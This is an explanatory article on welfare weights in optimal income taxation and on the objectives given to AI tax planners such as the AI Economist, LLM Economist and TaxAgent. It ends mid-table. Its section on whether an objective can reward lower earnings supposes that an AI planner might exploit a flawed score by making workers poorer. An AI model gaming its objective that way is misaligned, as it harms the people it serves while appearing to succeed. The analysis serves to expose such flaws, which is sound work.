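# Choosing the social welfare objective for AI systems that design taxes and redistribution

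## What does a tax designer maximize, and what is a welfare weight?

Optimal taxation is the branch of public economics that studies which taxes and transfers would best serve a stated social goal. Its modern form dates from 1971, when the economist James Mirrlees framed the choice of an income tax as a maximization problem. In this problem, a government picks the whole schedule of taxes and benefits that scores highest on some measure of social welfare, knowing that people will work more or less in response. Economists usually solve such problems with algebra and computer simulation. In a newer line of research, an AI system searches for the schedule by trial and error in a simulated economy. Either way, somebody has to supply the measure of welfare, which determines how much a dollar is worth in one person's hands compared with another's.

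The literature calls the imagined (or artificial) decision-maker the planner, and the rule that turns everyone's outcomes into one score the social welfare function.

### The design problem

*An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (Mirrlees, 1971) assumes that people have the same tastes but different abilities, so an hour of one person's work produces more than an hour of another's. The planner sees what each person earns but not their ability or effort, so it cannot tell whether someone who earns $30,000 is a low-skilled worker on long hours or a highly skilled one on short hours.

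If the planner could see ability, it could charge each person a fixed sum based on it, and nobody could lower their tax by working less. Mirrlees worked out this ideal for one simple case and found that everyone would consume the same amount, while the able would do most of the work and end up with lower utility than the less able. An income tax can never produce that outcome, because a skilled person can always work fewer hours to earn the same income as an unskilled person and pay the same tax.

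Kaplow (2022), in *Optimal Income Taxation*, states the problem compactly. A person with wage *w* who puts in effort *l* earns *z* = *wl*, pays tax *T*(*z*) and consumes the rest, *c* = *z* − *T*(*z*). Utility rises with consumption and falls with effort. The planner chooses the function *T*, which represents the whole fiscal system, including payroll taxes, value-added tax and benefits in kind. At low incomes *T* can be negative, meaning a transfer, and a person who earns nothing receives −*T*(0). The slope of *T* is the marginal tax rate, the share of the next dollar earned that a person loses to tax or withdrawn benefits.

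Two constraints limit the choice. Taxes net of transfers must add up to the revenue the government needs for other purposes (the revenue constraint), and people choose the effort that suits them best under the schedule they face. The second constraint makes the problem hard. Following a result that Francis Edgeworth published in 1897, Piketty and Saez (2012) show in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation* that if earnings were fixed, and an extra dollar did less for people the more they had, a planner maximizing the sum of utilities would confiscate all income and hand it back in equal shares. But when people choose how much to work, everyone would stop working under that schedule.

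So the planner trades a more equal division against a smaller total. How much to redistribute depends partly on how strongly people's work responds to taxes, which economists can try to measure. It also depends on how much more a dollar is worth at the bottom of the income distribution than at the top. Mirrlees left out saving, migration and differences in tastes and family size. Much of the later literature adds them, but in every version the answer still depends on the relative worth of a dollar at different incomes.

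### What goes into the value of a dollar

A welfare weight is the social value of one more dollar of consumption for a given person, relative to others. Piketty and Saez write it as

*g* = *ω* × *G*′(*u*) × *u*′(*c*) ÷ *p*

Here *u*′(*c*) is marginal utility, the amount by which one more dollar raises this person's utility. *G*′(*u*) is the amount by which one more unit of this person's utility raises the social score. The Pareto weight *ω* is a fixed multiplier attached to the person. The last term, *p*, is the value of a dollar in the government's hands. It is the same for everyone, so it drops out when one compares two people. The planner's taste for redistribution enters the formulas for optimal taxes only through *g*, which makes it easy to confuse *u*′(*c*), *G*′(*u*) and *ω*. An example with two people shows how they differ. One person consumes 20,000 dollars a year and the other 80,000.

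**Diminishing utility of money.** Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, a common choice. Marginal utility is then one divided by consumption, so a dollar adds 1/20,000 to the poorer person's utility and 1/80,000 to the richer person's. A planner who counts everyone's utility equally therefore values a dollar four times as much when it goes to the poorer person, even without any special concern for the poor.

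In *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income*, Kaplow (2008) treats the rate at which marginal utility falls with consumption as a matter of fact, which can be seen, for instance, in how much people will pay to avoid risk. Logarithmic utility has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1. Most estimates are at least that high, many economists favor a value between 1 and 2, and some studies find far higher values. At 2, marginal utility falls with the square of consumption, so a fourfold difference in consumption changes marginal utility by a factor of sixteen instead of four.

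Piketty and Saez are less sure that facts can settle it. They argue that nobody can observe marginal utility and compare it between people, and that even if someone could, society would hardly accept giving more money to people who happen to enjoy spending it more. They would allow for real needs, such as medical costs or dependent children, but otherwise apply the same curve to everybody and treat its curvature as society's taste for redistribution. On this view, the factor of four is already a value judgment. Data on risk-taking may inform that judgment but cannot replace it. Such data are relevant because people who fear being poor would probably want more redistribution if they did not know their place in society.

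**Aversion to unequal utilities.** A planner may also hold that a gain in utility matters more when it goes to someone who has little utility. This is a value judgment on any view. In Kaplow's illustration, the social score is the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, which are themselves logarithms of consumption. For the two people here, with consumption in dollars, utilities are about 9.9 and 11.3. The extra concern multiplies the poorer person's fourfold advantage by the ratio of the two utilities, 1.14, raising it only to about 4.6. The effect is small because logarithmic utilities are close together even when incomes are far apart.

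But that result depends on where utility is set to zero. If we measure consumption in units of 10,000 dollars, the two utilities become 0.69 and 2.08. The extra factor is now 3, and the poorer person's dollar counts twelve times as much as the richer person's, although nothing about the two people has changed. Kaplow argues that the zero point has to stand for something real, perhaps the level of consumption below which life would not be worth living, and that people's behavior when they face deadly risks could in principle reveal it. Until someone fixes the zero point, an instruction such as "be moderately averse to unequal utilities" has no definite meaning.

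**Pareto weights.** A Pareto weight multiplies a person's utility, whatever their income. If the richer person has a Pareto weight of 4 and the poorer one a weight of 1, then under logarithmic utility an extra dollar counts the same for both, because 4/80,000 equals 1/20,000. Saez and Stantcheva (2013) state in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* that, in general, a person's Pareto weight equals their welfare weight divided by their marginal utility. With diminishing marginal utility, a planner therefore cannot give everyone's dollars equal weight and everyone's utility equal weight unless everyone consumes the same amount.

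Welfare weights also change with policy. If 10,000 dollars moves from the richer person to the poorer without loss, their consumption becomes 70,000 and 30,000 dollars, and the poorer person's weight falls from four times the richer person's to about 2.3 times. In his 2022 article, Kaplow warns about simulations that hold welfare weights fixed while comparing different policies or different assumptions about work. Each run then implicitly maximizes a different social welfare function, which the reader can't easily see.

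### The standard objectives in one formula

With equal Pareto weights, a single expression covers the objectives that tax theorists use most. For each person *i*, take utility *u*, raise it to a power, and add up:

*S* = Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−*ε*) ÷ (1−*ε*)

The parameter *ε* is the planner's inequality aversion, here aversion to unequal utilities. (At *ε* = 1, the logarithm of *u* replaces the fraction, and utilities must be positive.) When *ε* is zero, *S* is the sum of utilities, the utilitarian objective. As *ε* rises, gains to better-off people count for less relative to gains to worse-off people. As *ε* approaches infinity, only the worst-off person counts, which is the maximin objective.

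Economists often call maximin "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls. The label is loose, because Rawls wanted to judge people's positions by what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than by utility. Stern points out a technical advantage of maximin in *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation*. Applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utility leaves the same person worst off, so the zero-point problem disappears.

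John Harsanyi made a serious argument for stopping at *ε* = 0 in the 1950s. He reasoned that a rational person with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society would want the highest expected utility, which amounts to the utilitarian sum. Kaplow adds an example in which identical people all favor a gamble that slightly raises their expected utility but leaves some of them worse off than others. A planner with *ε* above zero may want to undo the gamble once it has played out, although everyone would vote to take it again. This reversal counts against the planner if fairness concerns people's prospects, but not if it concerns how their lives turn out.

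Many tax simulations skip utility and apply the same kind of formula directly to consumption, with a parameter *γ* in place of *ε*. A person's welfare weight is then proportional to *c*^(−*γ*), where *γ* measures aversion to unequal consumption. For the two people in the example, this formula gives the following.

| Aversion to unequal consumption (*γ*) | Value of the poorer person's dollar, relative to the richer person's | Least that must arrive of a dollar taken from the richer person | Share of total consumption worth giving up for full equality |
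|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 dollar | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 cents | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 25 cents | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | about 6 cents | 36% |
| Without limit (maximin) | Only the poorer person's dollar counts | Any amount above zero | 60% |

The third column shows what economists call the "leaky bucket". Redistribution loses something along the way, mostly because people work less, and the welfare weights determine how much loss the planner will accept on the next dollar. The last column follows the economist Anthony Atkinson. *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* explains that in 1970 he proposed measuring inequality by how much society would give up to eliminate it. At *γ* = 1, two people with 40,000 dollars each score as well as the original pair, whose average is 50,000. Atkinson's measure rests on what Sattinger (2019) calls the principle of transfers,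 which requires that moving a little income from a richer person to a poorer one raise total welfare.

*γ* is convenient, but it mixes the factual ingredient with the moral one. A value of 2 could describe a utilitarian planner in a population with risk aversion of 2, or a strongly egalitarian planner in a population for whom every dollar brings the same utility. New evidence on risk aversion should change the first planner's *γ* but not the second's. Standard formulas can't always separate the two ingredients afterwards. Kaplow shows that when risk aversion exceeds 1, the usual utility function takes negative values, most powers of it are undefined, and the algebra perversely makes a higher *ε* reduce *γ*.

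### Equal weights on dollars are weights too

Choosing *γ* = 0, the top row of the table, is as much an ethical judgment as choosing any other row, although it can seem to leave ethics to others. A planner who adds up dollars and ignores who gets them treats a dollar as worth as much to society at 80,000 as at 20,000. Under logarithmic utility, this is equivalent to using the Pareto weights of 1 and 4 above. The planner tolerates no leaks, so any redistribution that reduces output fails the test, however poor the recipient.

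Mirrlees saw this assumption behind many arguments for low tax rates on the rich. He called it "odd" to suppose that "any means of raising the national income is good", even one that diverts income from poor to rich. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on a post by the economist Robert Waldmann proposes to call the weights implied by adding up gains in money "plutocratic". Adding up gains in money can still be defended for a narrow question, such as whether a new bridge is worth its cost when a separate tax change compensates the losers. The defense fails for choosing the income tax itself, because that is the tax that would have to compensate them. Scoring policies by total income is even cruder, since it counts what an extra hour of work produces but ignores the burden of that hour on the worker.

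A planner who follows only the Pareto principle, accepting only changes that make someone better off and no one worse off, still relies on welfare weights when choosing a single tax schedule. The principle rules out wasteful schedules but leaves many others, some better for the poor and some better for the rich, and provides no way to choose between them. Under standard regularity conditions, as Saez and Stantcheva note, any outcome that is efficient given what the planner can observe also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities for some set of Pareto weights. An optimizer that returns a single efficient tax schedule has therefore applied such a set of weights, at least implicitly.

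## What have AI tax designers been told to maximize?

The AI Economist is the best-known AI system for designing taxes, and several later systems borrow its objectives. Researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard University introduced it in 2020. Its planner is a neural network that sets tax rates in a simulated economy, receives a score for the result and adjusts, a method known as reinforcement learning. The simulated workers also learn this way. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes this as learning on two levels. The workers search for the behavior that gives them the most utility under the current taxes, while the planner searches for the taxes that score best given how the workers behave. Both have to learn at the same time, because each new tax schedule changes which behavior is best for the workers.

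In the later version, published under the same title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) simulate a tiny economy of four or ten workers who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses that earn them coins. Some workers earn more coins per house than others. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the program returns the revenue to the workers in equal shares. As in Mirrlees's problem, the planner sees what workers earn but not how skilled they are.

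A designer can give this planner any objective that a program can compute. Zheng and colleagues chose two, and it takes some algebra to work out how much each one increases when a given worker gets another coin.

### A "utilitarian" objective with unequal weights

The 2022 article calls its first objective utilitarian, but the planner weights each worker's utility in inverse proportion to that worker's income. The 2020 paper listed three separate objectives: equal weights, which it called "utilitarian", inverse-income weights, and the Rawlsian objective. The 2022 article is also inconsistent about which income it means. The main text refers to income before tax, but the methods section refers to coins held, which include the effect of taxes and transfers.

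In their simplest experiment, Zheng and colleagues checked their method on an economy where 100 workers choose their hours once and utility rises linearly with after-tax income, so an extra coin adds the same utility to everyone. A planner that weighted workers equally would have no reason to redistribute, and since the program returns all revenue to the workers, it would do best not to tax them. The AI planner's objective used inverse-income weights, which account for all the redistribution it learned. Its tax schedule was nearly the same as the one standard theory recommends for that objective, and it scored far better than an economy without taxes.

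The main simulation applies the weights to utility that is already curved. Under logarithmic utility, a weight of 1/*c* changes the value of an extra coin from 1/*c* to 1/*c*². For the two people who consume 20,000 and 80,000 dollars, the poorer person's dollar then counts sixteen times as much as the richer person's, instead of four times. The formula discounts the rich twice, once because a dollar adds less to their utility and again because their utility gets less weight. The weights add one to the *γ*, or aversion to unequal consumption, that comes from the curvature of utility. A designer may want the ratio of sixteen, but readers who see the word "utilitarian" will assume the ratio is four.

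### The weights inside equality-times-productivity

The second objective multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is one minus a rescaled Gini index, so it runs from 0 (one worker has everything) to 1 (all have the same). Multiplying out the product shows that this objective gives some workers' coins more weight than others', though it appears only to balance two social goals.

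For *N* people, the Gini index adds up the income gaps between all pairs of people and divides by *N* times total income. The rescaling multiplies the index by *N*/(*N* − 1). When equality is then multiplied by total income, the total cancels out of the second term, which leaves

score = total income − (sum of all pairwise gaps) ÷ (*N* − 1)

Now rank people from the poorest (*k* = 1) to the richest (*k* = *N*) and give person *k* one more coin, too little to change the ranking. The coin widens the gap to each of the *k* − 1 people below and narrows the gap to each of the *N* − *k* people above. The sum of gaps therefore changes by 2*k* − *N* − 1, and the score changes by

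1 − (2*k* − *N* − 1)/(*N* − 1) = 2(*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1)

This is the welfare weight of the person at rank *k*. With four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0.

Suppose the four workers have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins. The score is 20 + 26.7 + 20 + 0 = 66.7. If the richest worker's income doubles to 200, total income rises from 160 to 260 and equality falls from 0.42 to 0.26, so their product, the score, is still 66.7. Coins that stay with the richest worker add nothing to the score. The planner still has reason to keep that worker productive, because part of what it collects from them goes to the other three. But it will accept any loss of coins, however large, in moving them away from the richest worker.

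The same objective gives only mild priority to the poorest. In a large population, a person's weight is close to 2 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who are poorer. The poorest person has a weight of 2, the median person 1, and someone at the 90th percentile 0.2. A dollar for the poorest person therefore never counts for more than twice a dollar for the median person, even if the poorest person is starving. Under logarithmic utility, by contrast, a person with a tenth of the median income has ten times the median weight. The weights also depend only on rank, so moving a coin from the third worker to the second raises the score by 2/3 whether they are one coin apart or a thousand.

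Economists know this family of objectives well. In the 1970s Amartya Sen proposed measuring a society's welfare by its average income times one minus the Gini index, which also weights people by rank but omits the rescaling. When multiplied by four for comparison, Sen's measure gives four people weights of 7/4, 5/4, 3/4 and 1/4, so in the example the score rises from 90 to 115 when the richest worker's income doubles. The rescaling is therefore why the richest worker's weight is exactly zero. The difference nearly disappears with millions of taxpayers, but with four workers it removes a quarter of the population from the objective. More recently, Laurent Simula and Alain Trannoy worked out optimal income taxes for planners who weight people by rank. Rank weights are practical because a tax reform changes incomes but usually leaves people in the same order, so the planner knows each person's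 weight before it knows the tax schedule. Weights based on consumption change with every reform.

The AI Economist's version also leaves out the burden of work. Its workers lose utility when they labor, but equality-times-productivity counts only their coins. If a worker gives up some income for free time they value more, they are better off, but the score falls (unless they are the richest). The objective is therefore not welfarist, meaning that it does not judge policies by people's utilities alone, and it can conflict with the Pareto principle. Leaving out the burden of work also pushes toward lower tax rates. Someone who drops their last hour of work because of a tax loses almost nothing, since that hour was barely worth working. A planner concerned with utility therefore counts mainly the lost tax revenue, while equality-times-productivity also counts the lost take-home pay.

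*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) trains a tax planner in a similar world of resources, houses and trade, and still treats the product of equality and productivity as the indicator of overall social welfare.

### Which tax wins depends on the score

In the 2020 experiments, the planner trained on equality times productivity scored 16% above the next best policy. That policy came from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which computes tax rates from the income distribution, the welfare weights and how strongly people respond to taxes. Compared with an economy without taxes, the AI planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The comparison with the Saez formula was uneven because Zheng and colleagues used welfare weights of one divided by income, so the formula optimized a different objective from the one they scored it on. They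 acknowledge this, but add that these weights also tended to raise equality times productivity.

The 2022 experiments gave the formula a better chance by tuning the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep one percent more of each dollar. A standard regression on the simulated data gave 0.87. Zheng and colleagues instead tried many values and used whichever scored best on each objective, which was around 3 for the inverse-income objective in the four-worker economy. They attribute much of the difference to trade between workers. When a tax discourages the most skilled builder, the others sell less wood and stone, and the formula assumes there are no such effects.

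Against this stronger baseline, the AI planner's lead with four workers was more than 8% on the inverse-income objective and more than 12% on equality-times-productivity. With ten workers, the leads were 2% and 8.6%. The percentages for the two objectives can't be compared directly, because the inverse-income score is an average of utilities and its percentages depend on where the zero point of utility is set. Equality-times-productivity is an amount of coins, so a percentage of it has a clear meaning.

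The ranking of the other policies depended on the objective. The Saez schedule always scored higher than a stylized version of the 2018 US federal income tax on the inverse-income objective, but the US schedule often scored higher on equality-times-productivity, especially with ten workers. The AI planner learned similar taxes for both objectives with four workers, but with ten it set lower rates overall for equality-times-productivity. One would expect lower rates from an objective that counts all lost income and gives the very poorest only modest priority, but Zheng and colleagues caution that these economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules.

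An experiment with people had a similarly split result. In 2020 Zheng and colleagues recruited US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a simplified version of the game, without trading, in groups of four and for real money. They ran 125 five-minute games and dropped 14 in which output was very low, a sign of connection failures or absent players. A tax schedule taken from the AI planner did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality-times-productivity and better on utility weighted by inverse income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from the AI Economist's results more generally that the ranking of tax policies depends on the choice of social welfare function.

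The clearest demonstration comes from a newer planner whose objective was changed while almost everything else stayed the same. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of the US economy built from household survey data and national accounts. A language model proposes tax policies, tests them in the simulator and selects one. The paper compares its choices with those the same model makes without the simulator.

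When the goal was gross domestic product (GDP), the better foresight from simulator access led the model to choose generally lower and less progressive income taxes. By 2025, simulated output was 8.89% higher and hours worked 13.29% higher. When the goal was social welfare, simulator access led it to choose higher and more progressive taxes. Aggregate welfare in the final year rose by 34.40%, while hours fell by 12.39% and output by 11.11%. Hours rose by a larger percentage than output under the GDP goal, but that goal does not count additional work as a loss.

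### Can an objective reward lower earnings?

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the AI Economist's neural networks with a large language model that plays both the workers and the planner. The planner's objective is to maximize the sum, across all workers, of each worker's utility divided by their pre-tax income. It proposes changes to the tax rates based on a record of past tax schedules and the welfare each produced. The main experiments simulate up to 100 workers, with skills drawn from US Census data and short biographies describing, for example, a tax-averse entrepreneur or a teacher who favors public spending. In one variant, workers also vote on who becomes the planner.

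With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher than the US federal schedule. A Saez schedule, which Karten and colleagues found by making small changes to the planner's solution and keeping the best result, scored 114% higher than the federal schedule. The Saez schedule also scored higher than the planner's in a simpler case with three brackets. As with the AI Economist's 8%, the 93% is a gain in score and does not mean that workers were nearly twice as well off.

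This objective discounts the rich twice, because an extra dollar adds less to a richer worker's utility even before the weights are applied. Because a worker's weight depends on earnings, which taxes influence, the planner can also raise that weight by getting the worker to earn less.

Suppose the two people earning 20,000 and 80,000 dollars consume what they earn and have logarithmic utility in dollars (one of the curves in the family that Karten and colleagues use). Their utilities are 9.90 and 11.29, and dividing each by earnings and adding the results gives a score of 0.00064. Halving the richer person's pay while their hours stay the same makes that person worse off and nobody better off, yet it raises the score by 19%, to 0.00076. Halving the poorer person's pay instead raises it by 67%. If income is counted in units of 10,000 dollars, halving the richer person's pay still raises the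 score, but halving the poorer person's pay lowers it. The unit of account can therefore determine whether such an objective rewards making the poor poorer. The objective is also undefined for a person who earns nothing, which is awkward for a tool meant to design transfers.

These figures show what the formula permits, but the planner in the experiments does not seem to have exploited it. Karten and colleagues report that the pre-tax income distribution stayed stable and that total labor supply held up. Workers in the experiments choose their own hours, and a planner that discourages work also has less revenue to redistribute. A stronger optimizer, or one that controls more than a few tax rates, might find the loophole.

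The AI Economist's version is safer, but its score can still rise when a worker gets poorer. It rescales the weights to sum to one, so the score is a weighted average of utilities and doesn't depend on units. Under logarithmic utility and equal hours, the four workers with 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins give a score of 2.79. Doubling the richest worker's income lowers the score to 2.76, because that worker's high utility gets less weight in the average. Halving it raises the score to 2.81. With less sharply curved utility, a worker has to be further above the rest before extra income lowers the score, and when utility is linear in coins it never does. The Saez formula leaves out this effect because it takes each person's weight as given, but a system that searches for the highest score can raise it by making the richest worker poorer.

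The table shows the value of one more coin for each of the same four workers under each objective, relative to a coin for the poorest worker and leaving aside the effort of working.

| Objective | 10 coins | 20 coins | 30 coins | 100 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equality-times-productivity | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithmic utilities | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
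| Inverse-income weights on logarithmic utility, weights held fixed | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| The same, weights rescaled and updated as incomes change | 1 | 0.13 | 0.03 | slightly below 0 |
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who wants the steep weights of the fourth row without the defect of the fifth can use the sum of −1/*c* over all people, which is the standard formula with *γ* = 2. This sum gives the same relative values and always rises when someone gains.

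### When nobody states the objective

A language model can also set taxes without any formula. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) have one act as the government of 50 simulated households for 120 months. They give the model a list of everyone's income and wealth, past tax rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality. They then tell it to adjust the rates to build the society "that you consider best for society" and give it total freedom. In the sample prompt, the model had started with the US federal rates of 10 to 37% and switched after three months to rates of 10 to 45%.

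Wang and colleagues then judge the result by equality times productivity, on which TaxAgent beat the US schedule, the Saez schedule and an untaxed economy in the long run. This score doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve. The prompt mentioned equality and productivity, which may have steered the model toward both, but it didn't say how to weigh one against the other. Wang and colleagues also compute both measures from households' wealth, so a household that spends its savings on goods lowers measured productivity. Their untaxed economy had the lowest productivity, while in the AI Economist's simulations the untaxed economy always had the highest. In a simulator like Wang and colleagues', a planner can favor redistribution without putting much weight on the poor, because redistribution doesn't appear to reduce productivity.

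Wang and colleagues present the model's judgment as an advantage over fixed assumptions about welfare. If so, the leanings of language models matter. The evidence on these leanings so far comes from small allocation problems, not taxes.

One experiment allows a rough translation into welfare weights. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. They fitted the model's offers to a standard equation in which a player who is ahead loses some satisfaction for each dollar of the gap. The estimated loss was 0.54 per dollar, against typical human values of 0.2 to 0.3. This implies that the model valued a dollar for the poorer player at about 1.2 times a dollar for itself, compared with about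 0.25 to 0.43 times for people. Gemma-7B is a small, old model, and it was dividing its own winnings instead of other people's, so the figure is weak evidence of the weights a current model would apply as a tax planner.

Newer models do not show the same generosity. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave a range of language models the questions that 150 people had answered. Each question describes ten items divided among four people and asks whether the respondent accepts their own share or would rather swap. The models strongly favored divisions in which nobody prefers another person's share, and were less willing than people to accept weaker standards of fairness that people often found good enough. They readily took swaps that helped both sides but, unlike people, almost never gave something up for another's benefit. Individual answers matched those of the paired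 human in 55 to 67% of cases. Larger models and models trained to reason at length did not match people better, and further training on human answers mostly taught the models to repeat the most common answer.

The answers also shift with the wording. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash about general principles, then gave them concrete choices in which only one detail varied. Small changes often flipped the choice. On questions of equality and fairness, the probability that a model followed a given principle moved by an average of 20 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for Gemini, compared with about 36 across all topics. These models are now several generations old. Han and colleagues read the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two other open models of about the same age, and found that these models also responded more to how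 a question was put than to the properties of the division. A planner with a prompt like TaxAgent's could therefore apply different welfare weights after a minor edit to its instructions. Wang and colleagues tested whether their results held when they changed the underlying language model, but they did not test the effect of rewording the prompt.

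## How far does the tax schedule move as the objective becomes more averse to inequality?

Welfare weights affect people only through the resulting taxes and transfers, and a large change in the weights sometimes changes the taxes very little. A planner with moderate inequality aversion already sets the rate on the highest incomes close to its limit. If it becomes more averse, it mostly raises the rates on low and middle incomes and the grant to people who earn nothing. Both results follow from a formula for the best marginal tax rate at each income.

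### Deriving the rate from a small reform

Mirrlees's condition for the best tax rate is hard to interpret. Saez (2001), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, reached an equivalent condition by asking whether a small change to the schedule would improve it. The resulting Saez formula served as a baseline for the AI Economist.

Suppose 1,000 people pay tax. Twenty earn between 50,000 and 51,000 dollars, and 400 earn more than that. The government raises the marginal tax rate in this band from 30% to 31% and leaves every other rate unchanged.

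Each of the 400 people above the band now pays 10 dollars more, which is 1% of the 1,000 dollars they earn inside it. The tax on their next dollar is the same as before, so they have no new reason to work less. The government collects 4,000 dollars and splits it equally among all 1,000 people. If a dollar is worth 0.6 times as much to the 400 as it is on average across the population, their loss counts as 2,400 dollars. The net gain so far is 1,600 dollars.

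The 20 people inside the band now keep 69 cents of an extra dollar instead of 70, a fall of about 1.4%. With an elasticity of taxable income of 0.25, each of them earns about 180 dollars less. Earning less hardly affects their welfare, because those last dollars were barely worth the effort. But the government loses 30% of the missing earnings, a total of about 1,070 dollars. The gain of 1,600 exceeds this loss, so the rate should rise further. The loss grows as the rate rises, and it equals the gain at a rate of 39%.

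To write this generally, let *H* be the share of people who earn less than *z*, and *h* the share of people per dollar of income around *z*. The net gain from taxing those above the band is proportional to (1 − *G*) × (1 − *H*). The loss from lower earnings inside it is proportional to *e* × *z* × *h* × *T*′ ÷ (1 − *T*′). Setting the two equal and solving for the tax rate gives

*T*′(*z*) = (1 − *G*) ÷ (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

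- *T*′(*z*) is the marginal tax rate at income *z*.
- *G* is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than *z*, relative to the average for the whole population (0.6 in the example).
- *e* is the elasticity of taxable income for people who earn *z*.
- *a* is *z* × *h* ÷ (1 − *H*). It compares the income that the higher rate discourages with the number of people who pay more. In the example it is 50,000 × 0.00002 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5.

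This version of the formula appears in Saez and Stantcheva, who show that it also holds when the weights come directly from fairness judgments. It assumes that people who lose a fixed sum do not work more to make up for it. Saez's longer formula allows for this extra work, which makes the best tax rates higher.

Because *G* and *a* both change when taxes do, economists use simulations to get a whole tax schedule from the formula. For the very highest incomes, though, the formula is nearly enough on its own.

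### The top rate

High incomes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the average income above any high threshold is a fixed multiple of the threshold, *a* ÷ (*a* − 1). Saez found that this multiple stayed close to 2 in US wage data for 1992 and 1993, for thresholds from 150,000 dollars to 30 million, so *a* was also about 2. Diamond and Saez, in *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (2011), used an *a* of 1.5, which means a fatter tail and a multiple of 3, and an elasticity of 0.25. The table applies the formula with *a* = 1.5 to that elasticity and two higher ones.

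| Weight on top earners' dollars | Top rate if *e* = 0.25 | Top rate if *e* = 0.5 | Top rate if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 40% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A weight of 1 means a top earner's dollar counts as much as the average dollar. The government then gains nothing by taxing top earnings and does better to raise revenue by charging everyone the same amount.

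The table gives a top rate of 57% both for an adviser who gives the richest no weight and believes the elasticity is 0.5, and for one who gives them half the average weight and believes it is 0.25. A rate of 40% fits three different combinations of weight and elasticity. A dispute about values can therefore look like one about facts, since someone who wants to protect high incomes can argue for a higher elasticity and never mention weights. The choice of elasticity can also have this effect unintentionally. The AI Economist tuned the elasticity in its Saez baseline upward, which lowered the baseline's tax rates much as a higher weight on the rich would have.

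Saez's top tax rates varied more with how strongly people respond to taxes, which is uncertain, than with the weight given to the richest. With *a* at 2 and no weight on the richest, the rates ranged from 43% to 83%, depending on the assumed response. Raising the weight to 0.25 lowered each rate by three to eight percentage points.

For most inequality-averse objectives, the weight on the richest is already far below 0.25. Under the *γ* formula for aversion to unequal consumption, people who consume at least 20 times the average have a weight of at most 0.22 at *γ* = 0.5. With *a* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.25, this gives a top rate of at least 67%. At *γ* = 1 the weight is at most 0.05 and the rate is about 72%. At *γ* = 2 the rate reaches 73%, the maximum for any amount of aversion, because a higher rate would raise less revenue. Almost all of the increase in the top rate occurs between *γ* = 0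 and *γ* = 1.

### What maximin does to the rest of the schedule

In Mirrlees's model the worst-off people typically earn nothing and live on the grant. The grant is whatever tax revenue remains after the government's other needs, divided equally among everyone. A maximin planner therefore helps the worst-off most by raising as much revenue as possible. In the formula, everyone with earnings has a weight of zero, so *G* is zero and the rate is 1 ÷ (1 + *a* × *e*) at every income. (If the worst-off also work, this is only an approximation.)

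In the example above, maximin raises the best rate at 50,000 dollars from 39% to 62%, holding *a* and *e* fixed. Many people above that income are only moderately well off, and a maximin planner gives no weight to their dollars, while a planner that adds up utilities gives them a good deal. At the top, moving from *γ* = 1 to maximin adds only about one percentage point.

*Optimal labor income taxation under maximin* (2010) proves a general version of this comparison. If losing a fixed sum does not change how much people work, marginal tax rates are higher under maximin than under other utility-based objectives almost everywhere except at the very top, so the maximin rates are an upper bound on the others.

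*Optimal marginal and average income taxation under maximin* (Boadway and Jacquet, 2008) gives fairly mild conditions under which marginal rates fall all the way up the skill distribution. Average tax rates, meaning total tax as a share of income, first rise and then fall. A more egalitarian planner may therefore not choose a more progressive schedule. A high marginal rate on low earnings collects money from nearly everyone who works while discouraging only the few people at that income, whose earnings are small anyway. However, those low earners lose most of the grant as soon as they start to earn.

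A planner can also apply a worst-case rule to its own uncertainty rather than to the worst-off people, with the opposite result. Vairo (2025) studies a planner who does not know what opportunities workers have to earn income and prepares for the worst possibility. The best schedule then has constant or rising marginal rates, whatever the planner's taste for redistribution. Both rules are called "max-min", so an instruction to optimize for the worst case should specify which rule to use.

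### Simulated schedules

Mirrlees computed tax schedules for two objectives. The first was the sum of utilities, with utility logarithmic in consumption. The second was more egalitarian, with the value of a dollar falling with consumption about as fast as it does when *γ* = 2. The table gives marginal rates near several points in the income distribution. He ran the egalitarian objective with several revenue requirements, and the ranges in its column cover the two requirements closest to the one in the utilitarian case, one slightly lower and one slightly higher.

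| Position in the income distribution | Sum of utilities | More egalitarian objective |
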